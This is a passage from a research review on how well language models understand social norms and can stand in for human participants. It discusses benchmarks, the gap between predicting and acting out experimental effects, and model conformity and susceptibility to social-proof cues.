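Defenders of the models can reply that a video test measures perception as well as knowledge of norms. EgoNormia makes this problem worse because each wrong answer suits a slightly different situation, so a model with perfect knowledge of norms would choose one if it mistook the scene. Rezaei and colleagues count misinterpreting the situation as a failure of normative reasoning, so their figure of under 25 per cent for perception errors may be too low. In one of their examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro took a scene for a leg press exercise and chose to support the lift, which looks more like a mistake about the scene than about norms.

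GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8 to 21.0 per cent when it was given a written description instead of the video. But another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions and may have left out or misread important details. In the simulated world of NormAct, where people wrote the descriptions, compliance tripled.

Some errors concern whose point of view the model takes. In their pilot, Jung and colleagues replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that option 51.6 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 66.9 to 32.4 per cent. It chose an action from an unrelated video only 9.8 per cent of the time. The model may be confusing the camera wearer with the person in view, so the result is not necessarily evidence of social proof.

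A second reply is that people disagree about the answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, had people review EgoNormia's answers, and the reviewers often objected, especially where an answer neglected safety. In a lawn-mowing video, for instance, the official answer was about clearing up later and ignored the mower. When two annotators independently worked through 20 clips for the researchers' own test, agreement was 0.91 on the reasons for acting but only 0.61 on the final choice of action. Several actions can be reasonable in the same situation, and a test that accepts only one answer marks the others wrong.

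The human score of 92.4 per cent should be read with care, because Rezaei and colleagues revised or rejected questions on which their annotators disagreed, so people were bound to do well on the rest. On a subset of 200 questions where five annotators agreed, people score 100 per cent by construction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 64.7 per cent on that subset is harder to dismiss, since disagreement among people can hardly explain it.

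The objection is stronger for the mugs. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes by hand, showed them to 210 people, and kept only the 51 in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. When the reported figures for these 51 scenes are pooled, people chose the expected object alone in only half of their responses and together with other objects in another third. Eleven of the models averaged about 53 per cent on the same scenes. The comparison is rough because people could tick several objects, but it gives little reason to think models are much worse than people at this task. When given a list of the norms, GPT-4.1 agreed with the answer key far more consistently than people had.

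### How both results can be true

The low scores on these tests are compatible with Strimling and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.5 was good at estimating Americans' ratings. Their scenarios each name one behaviour and one place, so the model doesn't have to choose between courses of action. Someone can know that helping and keeping safe are both good, and still make the mistake of stepping into the mud. In EgoNormia, errors of priority made up a larger share of the mistakes of better performers, and the largest share of people's. Models also had trouble deciding how to act on a norm they had been given. In NormAct, failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8 per cent of trials with no guidance to 21.9 per cent when the prompt stated the rule.

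Physical detail adds to the difficulty. "Reading in church" summarises a scene, whereas a model given a video has to pick out the relevant details, such as the firm ground or the dirty mug. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compared text with images on five norms. GPT-4o answered 98.75 per cent of questions correctly from text and 92.5 per cent from images. That gap is small, but the questions were explicitly about norms, so the model didn't have to identify that a norm was relevant.

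A rating task never requires that discovery. An experiment with simulated participants may require only part of it, because a prompt that mentions the tip jar already draws attention to the jar, much like the descriptions that helped Gemini 3 Pro.

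## The view that models know norms but do not act on them as people do

On a third view, simulated participants go wrong mainly when the model chooses their actions, such as what Mr. Garcia does even after the prompt points out the tip jar. A model can often predict how people would behave, but then behave differently when it plays them.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested eight models on 30 classic social experiments, first asking each model which way the result would go, then having simulated participants act the experiment out. All eight did much better at predicting than at acting.

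### From a social condition to a group outcome

Zheng and colleagues explain how this can happen with a diagram called Coleman's boat, after the sociologist James Coleman. It divides the path from a social condition to a group outcome into three steps. Suppose a café puts coins in its tip jar each morning and earns more tips as a result. First, the coins change what each customer believes and wants. Second, those beliefs and wants lead her to tip or not. Third, the customers' choices combine into the day's tips, and each tip also changes what the next customer sees.

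A simulation can go wrong at any of these steps. Zheng and colleagues prove that the outcome can be wrong even if the first step works perfectly and simulated participants have the same beliefs and goals as people.

One proof shows that simulated participants can hold the same beliefs as people and still produce a different treatment effect, because they act on those beliefs differently. Suppose people believe that cooperating is worthwhile with probability 1/4 in the control condition and 3/4 in the treatment condition, and that simulated participants hold this belief as often as people do in each condition. People cooperate when they think it worthwhile and not otherwise, so their cooperation rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4, a treatment effect of 1/2. The simulated participants always cooperate, perhaps because their training favours helpfulness. Their rate is 1 in both conditions, so the treatment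 effect is 0.

The other proof concerns the step from actions to the group outcome. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again and succeed if their second choices match. Player 1 always repeats her first choice. In the control condition, player 2 can't see it and repeats his own, so they succeed half the time. In the treatment condition, he sees her choice. A human player 2 copies it, which raises the success rate to 1, an effect of +1/2. A simulated player 2 does the opposite of what he sees, which lowers the rate to 0, an effect of −1/2.

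But every player, human or simulated, chooses 1 exactly half the time in each round of each condition. A researcher who compared only these rates would find that the model matched people perfectly, even though the treatment has opposite effects on the two.

Zheng and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a bias cascade. The proofs show only that one is possible. They also depend on an untested assumption about beliefs and goals, because the original studies recorded little of what their participants were thinking.

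### Thirty experiments, predicted and acted out

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called REFLEX to find out how real models behave. Each of its 30 tasks recreates a classic study in miniature and changes one social factor between conditions. One task is based on Damon Centola's 2010 experiment on how behaviour spreads through a network. Sixteen agents have four contacts each, and two have already adopted a new behaviour. The network is either random or clustered, which means that an agent's contacts tend to be connected to each other. In Centola's experiment with people, the behaviour spread further in the clustered network.

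In the prediction test, the model reads a description of the study and predicts the direction of the effect. In the other test, an effect simulation, the model plays all the participants under each condition, and the researchers measure the treatment effect. A typical task has eight agents and eight rounds. Each agent has the personality scores, age and education of a real survey respondent, and gets only the information a participant in its position would have. The prompt doesn't name the original study or its result. Agents choose from a fixed set of actions, such as contributing or voting, and ordinary computer code calculates the consequences.

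The researchers ran every simulation with five different samples of agents. They measured both tests with a net directional score, which is the share of effects that went in the same direction as in people minus the share that went in the opposite direction. The score runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

| Model | Predicting the effect | Acting it out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
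| GLM-5.3 | 0.847 | 0.453 | 0.393 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.800 | 0.293 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.753 | 0.287 | 0.466 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.713 | 0.200 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.707 | 0.260 | 0.447 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.680 | 0.307 | 0.373 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.647 | 0.260 | 0.387 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.533 | 0.140 | 0.393 |

GLM-5.3 was best at both predicting effects and playing the participants. It predicted the right direction for 27.6 of the 30 tasks on average. When it played the participants, the effect went in the human direction in 19.8 tasks and in the opposite direction in 6.2, and the other 4 showed no effect. The gap between predicting and playing was statistically significant for every model, although the confidence interval for GPT-6-Luna began at just 0.04.

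The prediction scores are less impressive than they look. In 27 of the 30 tasks, the expected effect is an increase, so a model that always answered "increase" would score 0.80. Only GLM-5.3 did better than that. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of many of these studies. A good score could come partly from recalling the literature, or from assuming that interventions usually work, and neither would much help an agent decide what to do in round three. Part of the gap between prediction and simulation may reflect inflated prediction scores. But the simulations were still poor, since between 21 and 35 per cent of their effects went in the wrong direction.

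The score also ignores the size of an effect. Any difference between the conditions counts, however small, so chance could decide many results in such small groups. A group of eight real people would sometimes show an effect in the wrong direction too, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test people on the miniature versions.

The researchers also ran a computer program that follows simple rules, which GLM-5.3 wrote in a single attempt. The rule-following agents saw only what the model's agents had seen. They scored 0.853, and all 30 effects went in the human direction when averaged over the five samples. The tasks are therefore solvable, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the models' low scores. However, GLM-5.3 wrote the rules with full knowledge of how each environment worked, which it didn't have when playing a participant, so the result doesn't show that it can describe human-like behaviour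 but not produce it.

One run of the network task suggests what goes wrong. In the clustered network, four agents adopted the behaviour in the first round and none did after that. The agents who connected their cluster to the rest of the network had turned it down, so only 8 of the 14 agents who could adopt it heard of it. In the random network, all 14 heard of it. In each network, half of the agents who heard of the behaviour adopted it, but the final adoption rate was 29 per cent in the clustered network and 50 per cent in the random one, the reverse of the human result. The effect went in the human direction in only one of the five samples.

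REFLEX takes the right answer for each task from one classic study. If that study's result doesn't hold for other groups of people, REFLEX could mark a realistic simulation wrong. Zheng and colleagues also drew all their agents from the same pool of survey respondents, regardless of who took part in the original experiment.

The gap also depends on the subject. On the six tasks in social psychology and group processes, the models scored 0.521 for predicting and 0.508 for acting, their lowest predicting score in any field and their second-highest acting score. These tasks do not support the view that models know more than they act on. The three tasks on culture and norms fit that view much better, with scores of 0.717 for predicting and 0.150 for acting, though three tasks is a very small sample.

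### Telling the model the answer

If a model already knows which way an effect goes, reminding it might help. Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3's agents the model's own prediction before they acted, and the score rose from 0.453 to 0.520. The improvement was not significant, but the confidence interval includes gains of up to 0.23. When the agents were given historical material about the classic studies, the score was slightly lower than the original, at 0.413.

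In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked older models how traits such as age and openness would affect how much money people send in a trust game. When the models then role-played people with those traits, their choices often didn't match their earlier answers. Showing the models those answers made their choices more consistent with them in only some models.

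Li and Ji's simulated participants linked action too closely to belief. To correct this, Li and Ji tried telling GPT-4o-mini that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. The error in the predicted effect on action fell by 2 points for one climate intervention, hardly changed for a second and rose by 8 points for a third. A model given the general pattern still has to infer what it implies for a particular person at a particular moment.

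The wording of the prompt mattered more than this extra information. Zheng and colleagues tested five versions of the general instruction that tells agents what role to play, all with roughly the same meaning. The worst scored 0.220 and the best 0.593. That difference of 0.373 is almost as large as GLM-5.3's gap between predicting and acting, and the best wording would shrink that gap to about 0.25. A researcher with a new experiment couldn't pick out the best wording, because that requires already knowing how people behave.

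*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger swing in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plainly worded persona and 23.0 per cent with a more descriptive version of the same persona. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, the same rewording changed its cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so interaction between agents nearly tripled the effect.

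The same thing happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as one would expect from a bias cascade. With DeepSeek-V3.2, however, interaction reduced the effect of the wording, so small differences don't always grow when agents respond to each other.

### Longer chains, worse results

If errors build up between the changed condition and the measured outcome, simulations should do worse when more steps separate the two. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 30 tasks into four levels by how much has to happen in between. The last column gives the average of their task scores at each level, across all eight models.

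| Level | What has to happen | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single action settles the outcome | 4 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Another agent or the environment responds once | 9 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Effects on the group build up over several rounds | 9 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Agents anticipate each other, combine information or pass on what they have learned | 8 | 0.08 |

The averages fell as expected, and the decline remained significant when the researchers allowed for differences between models and samples. It appeared only in runs where the model had predicted the effect correctly. That fits the theory, since a model that starts with a wrong prediction has less accuracy to lose, but only 190 runs had a wrong or uncertain prediction, compared with 1,010 that had a correct one.

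Scores varied widely within each level. One of the four shortest tasks scored 0, while a level 4 task on groups that solve problems with intermittent contact scored a perfect 1. The researchers assigned the levels by hand, using only the task descriptions and not the results. But many of the level 4 tasks require agents to combine scattered information, which may be difficult for models however long the chain is. The trend is evidence for a bias cascade, but it can't separate the effect of chain length from that of task difficulty.

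Stronger models might do better at every level. The eight that Zheng and colleagues tested were recent, but they didn't include the strongest public models of late 2026. Among the eight, models that predicted better didn't consistently have smaller gaps. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied 85 models trained with increasing amounts of computing power. They found that most simulations of opinions and behaviour improved with scale, but simulations of some human tendencies, including risk aversion, did not. All 85 models were small, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues, but it would be rash to assume that models can't exceed the REFLEX scores.

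### Describing a range of answers and producing it

Simulated participants can also go wrong before they interact, by making the same choice every time even when the model can describe how people vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the simplest form of this problem by asking GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A every time, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

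Other requests for randomness failed in similar ways. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 in about half of them.

The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. The natural logarithm of the odds between two answers is the difference between their internal scores divided by the temperature. For some of the tasks, that difference was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one at a temperature of 1. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17 (14 ÷ 0.85) to produce them, but the highest setting available was 2.

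The problem also appears in simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and had it answer as 100 different people. When they repeated some questions 50 times with the same persona, the answer never changed in 57 per cent of cases. Differences between the personas did not make up for this. On average, 46 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to move to a different option to match the real distribution, compared with 22 per cent when the model estimated the distribution directly. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question didn't help.

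If every simulated person does what most real people would do, a simulation can exaggerate or understate a treatment effect. Suppose 60 per cent of real customers tip when the jar is full and 45 per cent when it is empty. All the simulated customers then tip in the first case and none in the second, so an effect of 15 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 70 and 55 per cent, all the simulated customers tip in both cases and the effect disappears. Something like the second case happened in a REFLEX task on online ratings, where every simulated reader in one run voted a comment up, whatever its starting score.

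The failure seems to come largely from alignment. In three families of small models, the aligned version reproduced distributions less accurately than its base model. In OLMo 2, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 after the last stage of training. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model. These results fit Aher and colleagues' suspicion that alignment made their simulated participants too uniform. But base models were also unreliable, and failed on both of the uneven five-option targets.

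Newer models varied. When the target was 70 per cent, GPT-5.4 chose the more likely answer 77 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time.

A researcher who only wants to know what share of people would tip can ask the model for that share. This doesn't work if participants have to respond to each other, because the experiment then needs individual responses. For these experiments, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call. In their survey test, this reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 from asking for the share directly.

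### Participants who agree too much

Simulated participants also tend to be unusually pleasant. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models hold group chats, with each agent playing a different character. The messages were more positive and more alike than those in people's chats, and had fewer words of disagreement. Topics from the first few messages also dominated the rest of the conversation more than they did among people. In the one model tested with larger groups, the tone became more positive as the group grew beyond five.

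The characters that the models invented also had higher-status jobs, on the whole, than real workers do. Professionals make up about 10 per cent of the world's workers but were between 27 and 62 per cent of the characters. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, make up 40 per cent of workers but were at most 6 per cent of the characters.

Bian and colleagues suspect that alignment training is partly responsible for the models' positivity. In two datasets that developers use for this training, the responses people preferred were more positive than the ones they rejected, though this is only a correlation. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others, and o3 was no more positive than people in one of the two human datasets.

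Those datasets came from pairs of crowd workers making conversation, so they are weak evidence of how real groups behave when something is at stake. But more practical conversations support the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of GPT-4o's turns were polite when it simulated users, against 15 per cent of real users' turns.

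Agreeable agents might also give in to each other too easily, so a simulation could end in a consensus that real participants would not have reached. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that, in simulated debates, models changed their views more often than people did but in smaller steps.

Models that converse politely don't always behave generously. One REFLEX task tests whether people take less from a shared resource when others can see how much each person takes. The simulated participants took 68 or 69 of the 80 available units in the first round, whether or not the others could see. The resource had almost run out by the end of the second round, so visibility could have little effect after that. The simulated participants cooperated too little, so researchers can't assume that every model will err by cooperating too much.

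### Whether groups of models form norms

Some researchers let agents interact to see whether norms develop among them, for instance in a naming game, where agents have to settle on a shared name for something. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends one such experiment against the criticism that the models might just be repeating what they learned in training. The reply points out that groups favoured some names even when individual agents had no initial preference, and that small, committed minorities could overturn an established name, as they can among people.

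*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction could strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override an existing one, depending on the size of the group. Tests on single agents would miss this. But a shared name is only a convention, because no agent gains by using a different one.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, added temptation by using a public goods game. Each round, every agent in a group of four receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every member, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

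Agents could all contribute for many reasons, including imitation, so Muralidharan and colleagues also asked each agent privately what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. They ran the game for 20 rounds with four small, older models. Over time, the agents came to agree more on both questions, but they agreed more closely about what was typical. When the agents could talk before contributing, the standard deviation of their answers fell from 0.85 to 0.10 tokens for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable ones.

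The agents' contributions also tended to move towards their stated expectations. An agent that had given two tokens less than it considered acceptable gave about 0.4 more in the next round, other things being equal. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose stated acceptable amount had almost no bearing on what it did next. This looks like the gap between knowing and acting, although in a quarter of cases the model hadn't named an acceptable amount.

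It is doubtful that these expectations amount to a social norm. Asking about them raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, because each agent saw its previous answers when it made its next choice. The instructions also told agents that they could adjust to what the group seemed to expect, so some of the apparent norm-following may be instruction-following. Finally, Bicchieri's definition requires a belief about what others think one ought to do, which is not quite the same as what an agent itself considers acceptable.

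That experiment had no human participants for comparison. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people from a large experiment, who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The researchers had nine models play the same game and studied the closest match, a version of Llama 4, in detail. As with people, its agents cooperated less over the early rounds and then levelled off. In a grid-shaped network, they cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37 per cent for people.

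The individual agents were much less realistic. Their cooperation rates varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points rather than 17. In the round after defecting, agents also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the fluctuations in cooperation across the grid became more like those among people, but the remaining agents still didn't respond to their neighbours as people had.

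## Whether models respond to social pressure or only to repeated text

When agents respond to each other over many rounds, it is hard to tell what influenced any one of them. A simpler experiment fixes in advance what everyone else says. For example, the researcher tells a model that four other people chose answer B and sees whether it switches to B. Models often switch, but researchers disagree about why.

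Why a model responds as it does matters for simulations. If a simulated customer leaves a tip only because the prompt keeps mentioning tips, he will leave one whether or not the barista is looking. A simulated study of how being watched affects tipping would then find no effect, even if the effect in people is large.

### Asch's lines

Most of this work copies the line-matching experiments that Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Six to eight confederates sat with one real subject, and everyone answered aloud. On the critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of these trials. The average across 44 close replications was 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader's own replication in Bern found 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they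 paid subjects for correct answers.

The task isolates social pressure fairly well because the right answer is obvious. People who judge the lines without a misleading group are wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, so someone who repeats the group's wrong answer probably doesn't want to stand out.

Asch tested this by letting some subjects answer privately after hearing the group. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) report in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* that conformity fell from 43 per cent in public to 12.5 per cent in private. They interpret this drop as a measure of normative influence (the wish for approval), and the gap between 12.5 and 1 per cent as a measure of informational influence (taking others' answers as evidence). The split is approximate, because a person who writes her answer while everyone else speaks may feel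 like an outsider and resist the group for that reason. Still, a model that behaved like Asch's subjects would conform much less when nobody could see its answer.

### Plausible words and implausible ones

Early versions of Asch's conformity experiment for models replaced the line comparisons with exam questions. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models gave up their own answers more often as the number of confederates grew. The researchers compared agreeing and disagreeing confederates in only one model. In that model, the effect came from confederates agreeing with each other, and adding confederates who disagreed with each other made little difference.

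*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Models abandoned 11.2 per cent of their correct answers when one peer gave a wrong answer, and 22.8 per cent when four did. Peers were less persuasive when they said they were certain than when they only stated an answer, and slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason. This looks more like weighing evidence than giving in to pressure. Exam questions are often hard, and deferring to four people on a hard question can be sensible.

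Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, chose a fill-in-the-blank task because they wanted one that comes as naturally to a model as matching lines does to a person. They used ten sentences, including one in which a plain-looking soup was surprisingly "____". Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, first filled in each blank 100 times. A word counted as plausible to a model if the model wrote it at least five times. A different model then supplied words that the tested model had never written, some close in meaning to its most frequent answer and some far from it.

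The model then answered multiple-choice questions, most of which offered its favourite word, one rival and two fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone, then 100 times after reading that one other participant had picked the word it chose less often, and another 100 times each for two, five and ten participants. When the rival was another plausible word, the share of answers matching the group's choice rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. For words the model had never written, the rise with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the favourite, 24 if it was somewhat close, and zero if it was far.

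Informational influence would produce that pattern, because the same evidence changes a model's answers more when the model is already unsure. Suppose a model picks the rival answer 20 per cent of the time when alone (odds of 1 to 4), and treats each participant's answer as evidence that doubles the odds. Two participants bring the odds to 1 to 1, so the rival's share rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000, the same two participants raise the share only from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. Asch's subjects, by contrast, often gave answers they would almost never have given alone.

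But something like a wish to agree with the group could also multiply the odds, and its effect would also be visible only where the model was nearly undecided. In Asch's experiment, wrong answers rose from 1 to 43 per cent, which multiplied their odds by about 75. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a one-in-10,000 answer to less than 1 per cent. The zero for far words therefore doesn't rule out social pressure, because those words may be even more obviously wrong to a model than Asch's lines were to people.

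Rajasekaran and Vasileiou regard words that a model never wrote as the closer parallel to Asch's experiments. I would put little weight on the 30 points for near-synonyms, though, because a model that agrees to a near-synonym has hardly given a wrong answer.

### Removing the speaker

A typical conformity prompt both introduces other people and shows the model a wrong answer several times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two factors, using six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and questions from seven datasets.

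The model first answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each option. They then show the model its own answer, add six lines asserting the wrong option with the highest probability, and ask again. The conditions differ only in the apparent source of the six lines. The model always gives its most probable answer, so random variation can't cause a switch.

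| What the model read before answering again (B is the wrong option) | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7 |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5 |
| The same line from six numbered persons | 57.4 |
| Six named people, in conversational wording | 66.8 |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

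The effect did not require a named speaker, and numbered persons were slightly less persuasive than no speaker. Only the expert panel increased the effect, by 12.9 points, and expertise is mainly a reason to believe people rather than to fear their disapproval. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two of the models, the experts' advantage fell to 2.1 points.

Asserting an option that didn't exist overturned only 15.2 per cent of correct answers, so the models weren't just copying a letter. The effect didn't require exact repetition either, since six differently worded assertions overturned about as many correct answers as six identical ones (65.9 per cent). In a separate test on two of the models, a single line with no speaker overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, compared with 51.3 per cent for a single named speaker.

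Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the inserted answer as evidence, which would make most of the effect informational. One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Two models abandoned 97.0 per cent of their correct answers when the six lines had no introduction, and still abandoned 52.0 per cent when the lines were introduced as an unrelated random string. A person weighing evidence would ignore a string she knew to be unrelated. The drop shows that these models take some account of where an answer comes from, but part of the effect seems to occur simply because the answer is in the prompt, not because the models treat it as evidence.

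The no-speaker condition also probably doesn't remove every social cue. A model trained to be helpful might take a bare "The answer is B" as a correction from the user, which could explain why the anonymous line was so much more persuasive than the named speaker. Hu and Qu also tested small models and left the leading commercial ones to future work. Their result is a good reason not to count every changed answer as conformity, but the 66.5 per cent figure may not carry over to the models researchers would now choose for simulations.

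### Secret and public votes

To test for social pressure, we need experiments that keep the others' answers the same and change the audience. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its main example, a model attends a meeting of 20 people who vote on whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers the apple and that the people it has asked prefer the banana. Half the runs swap the fruits. The prompt has two versions that differ by one sentence, which says either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see the model's name and vote.

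When four people favoured the other fruit, four of the six models conformed more often if the vote was public. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B hardly conformed under any condition, and GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public vote but conformed much more when the prompt said the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six models conformed more with a review. The prospect of working with the same people again also raised conformity in four models, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, already conformed every time.

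Repeated text can't explain why a model votes differently in public, and neither can information about the fruit, because voting in public gives the model no more of it than voting in private. The models did respond to information as well, since five of them conformed more when the others had seen the room where the fruit would go.

The evidence is limited, however. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set five of the models to a temperature of 0 or 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The 120 runs are therefore much less informative than 120 people would be. A different wording might well change the result too, as it did in Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

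A sentence about a performance review also stands out in such a short prompt, so the model may treat it as a hint about what the researcher expects, as people in experiments sometimes do. And the model gives up only a fruit preference that the prompt had just assigned to it, whereas Asch's subjects contradicted what they could see.

Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. In roughly the first 25 layers, making the vote public changed this activity in a different direction from telling the model that the others were well informed. The researchers suggest that conformity may have a different mechanism in each case, though they describe the analysis as unfinished. But two sentences with different meanings would probably have different effects on a model's activity anyway.

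Bito and colleagues didn't run the fruit vote with people, so we don't know whether being watched changes the models' choices about as much as it would change people's.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) infers something like social pressure without varying the audience. Nine models received a private clue and the decisions of up to three colleagues, each with a stated reliability. In the most uncertain scenario, where clues and colleagues were right 55 per cent of the time, the models gave colleagues' decisions a weight of more than 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81, when the correct weight for both was 1. If the weights multiply the logarithm of the odds, as is usual in such models, the models treated a colleague who was right 55 per cent of the time as if she were right about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers call this "normative-like", but nobody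 in the scenario was going to approve or disapprove of the model's decision, so the models may just have misjudged the evidence.

### Who the others are

People conform more to their own group than to other groups. In a 1990 study by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues, 32 per cent of answers followed an obviously wrong majority when nobody mentioned groups. The figure was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the subject's own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another.

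Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, repeated this design with 12 open models and nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers grouped participants by colour (blue or green), by whether they were AI or human, or by model family. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 per cent of the time without groups, 16.7 per cent when the peers belonged to their own group and 7.6 per cent when they didn't. People also conformed more to their own group, but the difference was about 50 points for them and 9 for the models.

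Conformity was 16.4 per cent when the peers had the model's own colour and 4.2 per cent when they had the other. Repetition alone can't produce this difference, because the peers' answers are the same in every condition. It is also hard to see how the colours could be evidence for an answer, though a group label may affect how reliable a source seems, even when it shouldn't. Describing the peers as "safety-aligned" or not had a slightly larger effect, with 19.6 per cent conformity when they were described as aligned and 6.2 per cent when they were not. None of these labels changed what the peers could do to a model that disagreed.

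The models were least like people when another participant gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally cut conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. An ally from the same group as the majority did not clearly change the models' conformity. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. A simulated committee with one dissenter could therefore show the dissenter increasing conformity when a real one would reduce it.

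Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity in the condition without groups, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the group effects. A simulated participant's group loyalty may therefore depend on whether the researcher asks the model to reason first, a choice with no obvious counterpart in the human experiment.

### Best sellers

A shopper who reads "best seller" on a web page usually has no one watching, so shopping experiments test social proof with little or no social pressure. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models compare two products in a simulated web shop and put the better one in the cart. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence under one product's title saying, for example, that it was a best seller, that over 50,000 customers had bought it, or that it was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review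 site. Thirty people also chose between the same products.

Adding one of ten such sentences made people, on average, 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Among the models, the effect ranged from −4.0 points for GPT-4o Mini to 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. With the original prices and ratings, only eight of the 17 models exceeded the human figure, although Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as more easily influenced than people. The effects were largest when the two products had equal prices and ratings. GPT-5's effect, for example, rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points. People didn't take that version of the test, and they might also have relied more on the added sentence if nothing else distinguished the products.

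"Best seller" had the third-largest effect on the models, behind the Wirecutter recommendation and an offer of two for the price of one. The Wirecutter sentence seems to account for most of the effect on people. Models may therefore overreact to sales claims in particular, but 30 people are too few to measure the effect of a single sentence confidently.

Weak cues also look strong when products are otherwise equal. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that when two pairs of headphones were otherwise matched, GPT-4o nearly always chose the one with an extra sentence, even if that sentence was a neutral fact. To measure a cue's strength, they raised the price of the product with the cue until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows the percentage price increase at that point.

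| Added sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
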